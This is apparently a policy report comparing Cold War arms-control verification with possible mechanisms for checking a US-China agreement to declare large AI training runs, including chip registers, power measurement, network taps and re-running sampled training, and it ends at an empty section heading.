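Hiring gives some idea of how large an effort is. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic. Of 100 Chinese-born researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Some well-known researchers have returned to China, including the head of Moonshot and the head of AI research at the internet company Tencent, and an analyst who counted only them would get the direction of the flow wrong. Even an accurate count is a weak guide to what a lab's models can do, because it measures an input and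 a small team can build a strong model, as DeepSeek did with R1.

Procurement notices can show what a military wants to use AI for. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, studied 343 AI contracts that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies had awarded in 2020. They estimated that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, much of it on intelligence analysis and autonomous vehicles. Anyone can repeat the method at little expense. However, the notices are evidence of intentions and inputs and only weak evidence of capability, because they omit secret purchases and an ordered system may arrive late or work badly.

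Insiders are the only people likely to know what an unreleased model can do. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. A government that gets material like this learns how far a rival has got and can also use it to catch up. Satellites eventually confirmed Penkovsky's account of the Soviet missile force, but analysts today have no comparable way to check a single source's report about an unreleased model.

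### What the two governments say

The American government has said a good deal in public. CAISI's reports give its scores and methods, and the September statement on distillation accuses Chinese developers of taking capabilities from American models. There are signs that politics affects what gets published. In August 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the commerce secretary about reports that CAISI had been prevented from publishing some assessments. CAISI had lost two leaders in four months. Khanna (2026) also complained that CAISI no longer published its findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models.

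Khanna put the gap at "3-6 months", citing a news article, although CAISI's most recent overall figure was about six. A shorter lag made his case for a stronger CAISI more urgent. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that after K3 came out, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, used China's progress to argue against heavy regulation. Both men had reasons to stress how close China was, despite being on opposite sides of American politics, which is a good reason to go back to the scores.

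Judging by The Korea Times' account, Chinese officials have talked more about the dangers AI poses to security and government than about how far ahead the Americans are. The state-owned press has discussed the gap more openly. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported on 9 October that the gap was about 3 percent, the lowest on record. An American company's analyst had published that figure four days earlier, and it measured a difference in scores on one public benchmark.

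## Which agreements can be checked, and why

To check an arms agreement, a government has to judge whether its rival is keeping a particular promise, rather than estimate everything the rival can do. The rival may help by declaring its weapons, leaving them in view of satellites or letting inspectors in. But inspectors who can confirm a missile count can usually see other things too, so governments have often refused to let them in. The United States and the Soviet Union checked their first limits on missile silos without any inspectors. The ban on biological weapons has no inspectors either, and the Soviet Union broke it on an enormous scale for well over a decade.

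### From a promise to a judgment

Checking an agreement takes five steps:

1. Define the limited item. Negotiators choose something the other side can count, which is often not what they care about most. The first US-Soviet limits covered missile launchers because a satellite can photograph a silo but not a missile in a warehouse.
2. Exchange declarations. Each side lists what it has and where, which gives the other side specific statements to test.
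3. Monitor, with satellites, sensors or inspectors.
4. Resolve doubts. Most odd findings have innocent explanations, so the parties need a commission where they can raise them, or a right to go and look.
5. Judge whether a breach would come to light early enough to matter.

The last step determines how good the others have to be. Checks are good enough if

time to detect + time to decide + time to respond < time the violator needs to gain an advantage.

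Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed to limit their battleships but had no inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, show that British, American and French officials thought a battleship was too big to hide. Battleships also took years to build, so a government that learned of one late could still respond. Spies couldn't detect a ship slightly over the weight limit, but nobody thought such a small excess mattered.

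Later agreements relied on very different amounts of access:

| Agreement | Limited item | On-site inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Nuclear material in states without nuclear weapons | Regular visits by international inspectors |
| SALT I (1972) | Launchers for long-range missiles | None |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | None |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Up to 20 short-notice visits a year at first, and a permanent post at one factory on each side |
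| START I (1991) | Long-range launchers and the warheads attributed to them | 28 short-notice visits a year |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Up to 18 visits a year |

### Three inspections or seven

An underground nuclear test shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, and in the early 1960s seismologists couldn't always tell the two apart. The United States therefore wanted the right to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union. By early 1963 Khrushchev had offered three visits a year and Washington was asking for seven, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026).

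The American figure had started much higher. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, explain that the United States first wanted 20 visits, enough to sample 20 percent of the unidentified events on Soviet territory. That implies about a hundred such events a year. Suppose the Soviets secretly carried out five tests, and that inspectors chose events at random and always recognised a test site when they reached one. Their chance of catching at least one test would depend on the number of visits and on how many events seismologists had failed to explain:

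| Visits a year | 100 unexplained events | 30 unexplained events |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 43% |
| 7 | 31% | 76% |
| 20 | 68% | Over 99% |

On these assumptions, better seismology helped more than four extra visits, because three visits among thirty events would catch a violator more often than seven among a hundred. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious events, though a violator could also test in places where earthquakes are common.

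Daley describes both sides' figures for the number of visits as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. A particular number could not be derived from the science alone. The Kennedy administration treated eight to ten visits as enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy would have considered six or even five if the two sides could agree on how to conduct them.

A misunderstanding made the gap harder to close. On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting what he believed was an American offer of two to four visits. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, insisted he had said eight to ten, of which only two had to be in areas without earthquakes. Dean had been talking informally to a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter.

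Khrushchev objected mainly to what else the inspectors would see. He wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He had some reason to suspect American motives, since Eisenhower had valued inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his earlier offer. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each side could detect them from outside the other's territory. Underground tests remained legal, and both superpowers carried them out routinely.

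### Satellites, silos and a radar in the wrong place

The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze intercontinental missile launchers at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification or deliberately conceal launchers, so hiding a silo was itself a breach, whatever the silo contained.

Satellites also revealed a violation of the treaty on missile defences that the two countries signed at the same time. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside could help guide a defence of the whole territory. In the summer of 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of miles from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. Soviet officials said it was for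 tracking spacecraft. The United States formally accused the Soviet Union of a violation in January 1984. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation, and the Soviets dismantled the radar without putting it into service.

The negotiators had written a rule that analysts could check with photographs. Analysts would have struggled to prove what the radar was for, but they could measure where it stood and which way it faced. Even so, workers had been building it for several years before anyone noticed, and another six passed before Moscow conceded the violation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations for fear of harming negotiations. At Krasnoyarsk the United States did accuse the Soviets publicly within months, but it kept observing the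 treaty while it waited for an answer. It could wait safely because one unfinished radar gave the Soviets no usable defence.

The INF Treaty needed inspectors because the missiles it banned were small and travelled on trucks. The United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to enter American factories, and concluded that the United States couldn't accept such inspections.

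The final treaty allowed much less access, but allowed it where it was most useful. American inspectors lived outside the gates of a plant at Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made the permitted long-range SS-25. Soviet inspectors had a similar post in Utah. At Votkinsk the Americans X-rayed a section of each large missile through its canister, which could show whether the missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted one. Coe and Vaynman note that American officials knew the Soviets could still hide some violations, but thought the remaining risk acceptable. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991.

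Counting warheads requires even closer access, because a satellite can't see how many a missile carries. START I avoided this problem by assigning a number of warheads to each launcher, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. Counting launchers then gave an upper limit on warheads. New START limited warheads directly, and inspectors visited bases to check the declared number on particular missiles. The Arms Control Association reported that by February 2018 the United States and Russia had carried out 252 inspections and exchanged more than 14,700 notifications about the location and movement of their weapons.

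The United States and Russia stopped inspections under New START in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023 but said it would respect the limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, the State Department thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit at times in 2024, but was highly confident there had been no large-scale breach. Without inspections, satellites and other sources were good enough to rule out a big violation but not a small one.

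When New START expired on 5 February 2026, the United States had not replied to a Russian offer to keep observing its limits informally (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). The two countries now have no agreed limits on their long-range nuclear forces and no inspections of them. On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement contained no steps towards new limits.

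### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, has set figures for how much material it needs to detect and how quickly. A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and critics have long argued that a skilled designer would need even less.

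The IAEA's timeliness goals depend on how long it would take to turn each material into a weapon. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for material still inside spent fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

These goals are hard to meet by weighing alone. Take a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it with a standard error of 1 percent, or 80 kilograms. If inspectors want a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss and only a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the loss has to be about 3.3 times the standard error:

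3.3 × 80 ≈ 260 kilograms.

That is more than thirty significant quantities. Balancing the material accounts every month reduces the figure to about 22 kilograms, which is still nearly three significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras to check that nobody has moved material between measurements.

None of this helps with a plant the state hasn't declared. Before the 1990s the IAEA concentrated on declared sites, and Iraq came close to a bomb while under inspection. Many states have since agreed to wider access, and inspectors now also follow up tips from national intelligence agencies. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failure by the strongest verification system in any of three families of nuclear treaties. That record is encouraging, but these systems have faced only a few known attempts at serious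 cheating, and the record would not include undiscovered violations.

### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the three governments responsible for administering the treaty, had a veto. At about the time it signed, the Soviet Union was expanding its biological weapons programme under Biopreparat, an organisation that officially produced vaccines and other medicines.

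Western intelligence suspected this early on, mainly because some sites didn't look like ordinary medical plants in satellite photographs. The photographs couldn't settle the matter, because vaccine and weapons factories both need fermenters, sterile rooms and strict containment, nearly all of which is indoors.

The best clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory, and Washington raised the matter publicly in 1980. Eating the bacteria causes anthrax of the gut and breathing them in causes it in the lungs, but no Western doctor could examine the victims to see which they had, and several respected American scientists found the Soviet account plausible. By the mid-1980s the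 United States was formally accusing Moscow of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but it still knew little about how large the programme was, who ran it or which diseases it used.

Defectors supplied most of that. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in October 1989 and revealed that Biopreparat was a front for weapons work, including an antibiotic-resistant strain of plague. Ken Alibek, the organisation's former deputy head, reached the United States in 1992 and described a programme with tens of thousands of employees and factories that could switch to mass production in wartime. Their accounts agreed on the main points, although they had seen the programme from different levels. Some of Alibek's later statements about the most advanced research are harder to confirm.

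Pasechnik's information gave British and American leaders enough to confront Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites. The visitors saw chambers for testing how germs spread through the air and production capacity well beyond any plausible medical need. Their hosts said the work was defensive. The team found no weapons and could not establish what the sites had made in the past or whether the work had stopped.

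In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. An American team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson was then able to interview families and map where the victims had been. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory on the same day, and tissue that Russian pathologists had preserved showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. Thirteen years after the outbreak, this evidence settled where the anthrax had come from, but not how much the laboratory had been making.

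Russia, Britain and the United States agreed later in 1992 to exchange visits, first at non-military sites and then at military ones. They completed some of the non-military visits in 1993 and 1994. The arrangement then broke down, and Western teams never inspected the main military laboratories. In compliance reports in the 2020s, the United States still stated that Russia had an offensive programme.

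What visitors report also depends on what their government wants to find. Alibek joined a Soviet team that toured American sites in December 1991. By his account, he saw no sign of a weapons programme, but his superiors wanted a report saying there was one.

Something similar happened in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991, and it depended on luck that no verification system can count on. Coe and Vaynman note that most of Iraq's biological programme stayed hidden until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

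### When inspection reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that a *transparency-security trade-off* generally explains why governments so rarely agree to limit arms. Enough access to show compliance may also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit. Fear of cheating alone can't be the explanation, they argue, because a state that wanted a deal could let its rival inspect its arms.

Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. In each period, an attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. Success brings a gain of *G* over what the state would get if its rival caught and punished it. *S* is the value the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, and the watching state can use it to reward compliance. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the first state will comply if

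[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k,

where *τ* is the chance of detecting an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. Suppose *λ* is 0.2, *k* is 1 and *S* is 10. If *G* is 30, the watching state has to detect at least 38 percent of attempts. If *G* is 50, it has to detect 88 percent.

Now suppose that inspections with a detection rate above 60 percent would reveal so much about the first state's defences that its rival would rather attack than keep the deal. The two states can then agree on the less tempting weapon, with a detection rate between 38 and 60 percent, but no level of inspection works for the more tempting one. Without this upper limit, the model implies that they could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

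In the 1930s, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have exposed how low its stocks of war material were, which might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. The INF Treaty became possible after negotiators found a less revealing form of inspection.

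Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam's palaces and at the office that both concealed weapons work and guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, but it was weak evidence because a ruler who feared assassination would have behaved the same way.

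These arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the figure doesn't show that the trade-off caused 40 percent of the failures. The theory also relies on how severe governments thought the trade-off was. Soviet leaders changed their minds about inspections between 1983 and 1987, although their missiles had changed little. According to Coe and Vaynman, the leaders decided that their generals had been protecting bureaucratic incompetence more than military strength. If a new leader can see as mild a trade-off that the last one saw as severe, it is hard to say in advance which agreements are impossible.

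### Distinguishability and integration

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley applies to AI, describe the difference with two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell a prohibited or military use from a permitted or civilian one. Inspectors need to look more closely when it is low. *Integration* is how deeply a technology is embedded in a state's economy and armed forces. Close inspection of a highly integrated technology does more damage because it exposes other secrets.

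| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since about 1970 | High | Low | Several treaties, some with inspections |
| Nuclear material and plants | Low | Low | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Warships | High | High | Limits checked from outside |
| Biology since the 1950s | Low | High | Ban without verification |
| Cyber tools | Low | High | No limits on possession |
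| AI models | Low | High | No limits yet |

Agreements on long-range missiles are the easiest to check, because a silo looks nothing like a space-launch pad and inspecting a silo reveals little about the rest of the army. In the early 1960s, however, the Soviets used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and space launches, and a proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964 after Moscow rejected inspections. By the time of SALT I in 1972, missiles stood in silos and space rockets had become larger and more specialised. Vaynman and Volpe credit this change for the agreement, while Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Both changes happened over the same few years, so comparing 1964 with 1972 can't show which mattered more.

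Biology is at the other extreme, because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or anthrax, and inspecting a drug company's plant could expose commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. In the Soviet case, even visitors inside the buildings couldn't prove what they were for. Nuclear plants are also dual-use, but they are few and isolated, so a state that opens them to the IAEA reveals little about its other forces.

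Legitimate and hostile uses are harder to tell apart for cyber tools than for biology. Companies test their own networks with much the same software that an attacker would use, and often the only difference is whether the network's owner gave permission. To check that a state had no such tools, inspectors would have to search the computers of its intelligence agencies and armed forces, which no state would allow.

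AI models are in the same position. A model that finds flaws in software can help repair or exploit them, and the same model may serve banks, hospitals and military planners. Daley places computing hardware between missiles and biology, because a large cluster of chips is a visible industrial site but may be doing civilian, commercial and military work at once.

How much that matters depends on what an agreement limits. If it banned only AI training runs for military use, inspectors would have to find out what each run was for, but if it limited all runs above a certain size, they would need to know only the size. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that in the 1930s a ban on all motor vehicles would have been easier to check than a ban on military ones, though it would have meant giving up civilian vehicles. A general limit on AI training would also prevent some useful civilian models, and it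 wouldn't solve the problem of integration, because inspectors would still be inside a building full of other people's secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe tested their idea on 24 military technologies and 29 periods or episodes. Five technologies were both hard to distinguish and highly integrated at some point, and they found only one agreement on any of them, the Biological Weapons Convention. Their most detailed example is the failed talks on anti-satellite weapons. In 1978 and 1979 Soviet negotiators wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it.

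This evidence is broader than a few chosen cases, but five technologies is still a small sample, and the researchers assigned the scores using their own judgment. They also left out components such as microprocessors, so they did not test AI chips. They extrapolated their pessimism about AI from other technologies.

### Politics, and ways to show less

The ban on biological weapons might have had inspectors if governments had wanted them more. From 1995 to 2001 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would put defence work and commercial secrets at risk without catching violators. Daley accepts that the technology made the talks harder but also points to ordinary political disputes. Some of these disputes reflected the same trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets.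 Others, such as the one over export controls, would have existed even if inspections had exposed no secrets.

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* goes further and argues that both sides must be open to a deal before verification is worth discussing. New START supports this. Both countries had accepted its inspections and carried out hundreds of them, so a lack of verification techniques can't explain the treaty's end. Russia cited American support for Ukraine when it withdrew its cooperation, and Washington wanted a new treaty that included China. Vaynman has since written a book about domestic politics in which, according to the New Books Network, she argues that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or unrest can make arms control possible.

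Procedures can also reduce how much an inspection reveals. Under *managed access*, the host may cover equipment, switch off computers and limit inspectors to a few rooms they choose at random, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to answer their question in some other way. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 includes such rules, and inspectors have visited thousands of chemical sites, even though the chemical industry is as widespread as biotechnology. But in the treaty's first 25 years, no state used its right to demand a surprise inspection of a suspected site, so managed access has been tested much more at cooperative factories than against governments with something to hide.

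The X-ray machine at Votkinsk worked on the same principle, letting inspectors check one fact while keeping the rest hidden. It depended on a physical difference between two missiles that both sides knew about. With a fermenter, inspectors need to find out what someone made in it last year, and a thorough cleaning can remove most of the evidence. A neutral inspectorate could in theory see everything and report only whether the state was complying, but intelligence agencies can infiltrate it, as the CIA did in Iraq even though the inspectors worked for the United Nations.

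### Why software is harder still

Arms control has mostly relied on objects that stay in one place or take a long time to make. INF inspectors watched crews destroy missiles, and each destroyed missile reduced the total by one. But if a state deletes attack software in front of inspectors, they learn nothing about other copies. A limit of ten copies would also be meaningless, because the owner could make an eleventh in seconds.

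A few skilled people with ordinary computers can develop the software in any office, so analysts have little to photograph or count by satellite, and inspectors have no equivalent of plutonium to weigh.

Many cyber tools are also hard to verify by demonstration because, like the secret capabilities Green and Long describe, they stop working once the target learns of them. The owner would lose the weapon by showing it to an inspector. By contrast, the new types of missile that each side showed the other under New START worked just as well afterwards.

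Governments can still agree to limit behaviour. In 2015 China and the United States each promised not to hack foreign firms to steal trade secrets for their own companies. Neither had to declare anything or allow inspections, because victims could look for intrusions on their own networks. But victims of a breach can detect it only after the damage is done, and they have to work out who was responsible. American officials later accused China of breaking the promise, which China denied.

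An AI model shares some of these difficulties. Inspectors could never confirm that they had seen the last copy of its weights. But unlike a cyber tool, a model usually keeps working after a rival has seen what it can do, so developers can demonstrate models and even publish them. Training and running a leading model also takes thousands of chips, which inspectors can count.

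## Checking an agreement on AI development

Suppose the United States and China agreed to tell each other in advance about every AI training run above a set amount of computation. An undeclared run above that amount would break the agreement, but neither country would have to stop or shrink a project. Daley uses almost the same test case in War on the Rocks, with a jointly run technical body to receive and check the declarations. Suppose the set amount were 10²⁵ operations, the level above which European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks. Ten thousand H100 chips could finish a run of that size in about a month.

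No agreement like this exists or seems close. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that in September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks about AI in November, but did not agree to any limits. In November they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

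Daley thinks two rivals might exchange warnings if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. President Trump has little reason to sign an agreement if he believes what he said after the September summit, that the United States was ahead by at least a year and that "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

Both governments would also have to start collecting information they don't have. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (2026) points out that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. China's government has more power over its companies but divides the oversight among several agencies.

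The National Institute for Public Policy makes a more basic objection, that arms control is designed to count and cap weapons, while AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a good argument against treating models like warheads, but it is weaker against an agreement that only requires training runs to be declared, because that would count the use of chips, one of the inputs the institute lists, without capping anything.

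### Three claims to check

A verifier would have to establish that:

- both sides have declared all their large stocks of chips;
- the declared chips do what their owners say, and nothing else on a large scale;
- neither side has a large undeclared site.

A violator needs to defeat only one of these checks. Suppose the verifier would catch a false account of what declared chips did 95 percent of the time, a missing stock of chips 90 percent of the time, and a hidden site 30 percent of the time. A sensible violator would build a hidden site, so the chance of catching the violator would be 30 percent, and improving the other two checks wouldn't help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that a violator could also split a violation across several places, for example by doing half a run at a hidden site and half on declared chips. The verifier can allow for this by looking for violations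 half the size of the one that matters.

| Mechanism | What it can prove | What it reveals | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who is supposed to hold each chip | The size and location of a country's stock | Proposed; companies and customs offices already keep some of the records |
| Site inspection | The hardware matches the declaration | Layout, bottlenecks, other users | Possible now |
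| Power measurement | Roughly how much computing took place | The pace of work, and breakdowns | Meters for whole buildings exist; sensors designed for verification don't |
| Network taps | Data the owner produces later is what really passed through the cable | The amount and timing of traffic | Detailed design, not built |
| Re-running samples | A declared model and input produce the declared output | Weights and data, unless a secure facility does the work | Works in experiments on finished models; training needs more research |
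| Attestation by the chip | The chip ran approved software | Whatever the software reports | Commercial versions exist; none is secure enough against a state |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | A violation of any kind, but never that there was none | Anything the staff know | Possible now; effectiveness unknown |

### Accounting for the chips

A register would list each advanced AI chip under its own number and track it from the factory to the data centre to the scrapyard. Inspectors could compare the entries with the records of factories, shippers and customs offices, and then look for the physical chips.

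New chips are the easier part, because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Huawei's chips are harder to track, because its processors now come mainly from Chinese factories and outsiders disagree about who makes its memory. The register would therefore also need inspectors inside China's chip industry.

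Chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten found that Epoch AI had matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100e to the companies that owned them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very loose, since a million H100e could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in seven hours, and one percent of them could do it in a month.

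The agreement would also have to specify who declares rented chips. More than a third of the computing capacity that ChinaTalk attributes to China is in other countries. If the agreement covered only chips in the United States and China, a Chinese company could train a large model in Malaysia without declaring the chips it used.

A chip could help confirm its location between inspections. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out Beijing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*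 (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) warns that current chips probably aren't secure enough to stop an owner from tampering with the check. The check also can't locate chips that aren't on the register.

### Checking what the declared chips did

Inspectors could already visit a declared site if both governments allowed it. They would match the chips' serial numbers to the register and check how the chips are connected. But a chip looks the same whatever it is computing, so inspectors would confirm the hardware but learn little about its use. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) advises governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that later inspections would expose fewer military secrets.

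**Power measurement** gives a rough total of the computing done at a site. The verifier measures the electricity the chips use, works out how much computing that could support, and subtracts the work the owner has declared. A site with 100,000 H100e could carry out about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, so a 10 percent error could hide three undeclared runs. To be sure of noticing one run, the verifier would need an error of about 3 percent or less.

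Software can also use power and network readings to estimate whether chips are training a model. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised training with 95 percent accuracy, though only when nobody was trying to evade detection. Even at that accuracy, if 10 of 1,000 jobs were undeclared training runs, a classifier would catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about fifty others. It could help in choosing which jobs to investigate, but its results would not be enough to accuse anyone.

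**Network taps** record what goes in and out of a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. It computes a *hash* of each piece of traffic, a short code that changes if any of the data changes and that nobody can turn back into the data. The verifier receives only the hashes. Later it picks some at random, and the owner has to produce the matching data for a secure facility to examine.

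The device also rewrites parts of the traffic that could carry hidden messages, and it splits the light in the cable to the verifier so the owner can confirm that only hashes are leaving. Neither side has to trust a processor the other side built. Nobody has built the device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

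If a share *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With 3,200 random checks, the verifier has a 96 percent chance of detecting false records that make up 0.1 percent of the total, however much traffic there is. That is good enough to catch a company that regularly lies about its work, but the checks would probably miss a single theft of a finished model. A 200-gigabyte file of weights is only about 0.0002 percent of the traffic that a busy 100-gigabit cable carries in 90 days. If the file left in ordinary-looking pieces, 3,200 random checks would have less than a 1 percent chance of hitting one. The verifier would therefore need to check suspicious traffic as well as a random sample.

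A network tap at the edge of the site can't detect a computation whose results stay inside. Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding taps between the chips, which would reveal much more of both the work and the owner's secrets.

A verifier can test whether a developer did the training it declared by re-running samples of it. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights and records which data came next. The verifier picks an interval between two saved copies, repeats the training from the first copy on the recorded data, and checks that the result matches the second. Repeating 0.1 percent of a run of 10²⁵ operations would take a thousand H100s about seven hours.

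Checking a computation by re-running it is difficult because chips round their results, so the order of additions can change the answer. For example, when each result is rounded to three significant figures, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips do billions of additions in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests they are handling together. An honest re-run can therefore give slightly different numbers, and a dishonest owner could blame any mismatch on rounding.

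In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that widely used software for running finished models gave identical results down to the last digit when the setup and the number of simultaneous requests stayed the same, except in a few routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. To make its work checkable, an owner would need to record only one extra number at each step. Cankaya also reproduced the results of several types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor, so a Chinese verifier could, in principle, check work done on Nvidia chips that China can't buy.

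These experiments covered finished models answering requests and used only Nvidia chips, so they don't show that the method works for training or for Huawei's chips. *DiFR* (2025) points out that companies often mix several kinds of chip and software, which makes an exact match harder to get. Even an exact match would prove only that the owner did the declared work. The verifier would still need the power and network records to show that the chips did nothing else.

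**Attestation by the chip** would avoid much of this effort. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, which runs only approved software and uses the key to sign a statement of what it ran. Nvidia's H100 already has such features, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used similar technology to run confidential safety tests in a small trial with Anthropic. Ansari finds that these features aren't ready to cover a whole training cluster and don't protect the chip against an owner with physical access.

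An on-chip counter that securely records every operation would suit the agreement better still, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the counter. If work started now, a usable system would therefore be ready between 2032 and 2034.

Each government would also have to trust chips designed by the other side's companies. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They prefer separate devices, which could be simpler, use older manufacturing methods and be made under joint supervision. Ansari argues that protection against tampering doesn't have to be perfect, because although a state could open up and alter a few chips, doing this to thousands would be impractical, and random inspections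 might find the damage. A backdoor added at the factory would be a greater danger, since every chip would have it.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

Employees could expose any of the three kinds of violation, and relying on them requires no new technology. The agreement could protect and reward those who report a violation to the verifier, and could let inspectors interview engineers separately to see whether their accounts agree.

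If 200 people know about a secret run and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 87 percent. But employees of a secret programme share the same loyalties and the same fear of punishment, so their decisions are not independent. The Soviet biological weapons programme had tens of thousands of employees, yet the treaty banning it had been in force for 14 years before Pasechnik defected. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says it is unclear how effective whistleblowers would be, because that depends on how many people a violation needs and how loyal they are. Interviews have the same weakness, and they could expose trade secrets or put staff at risk.

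### Finding an undeclared site

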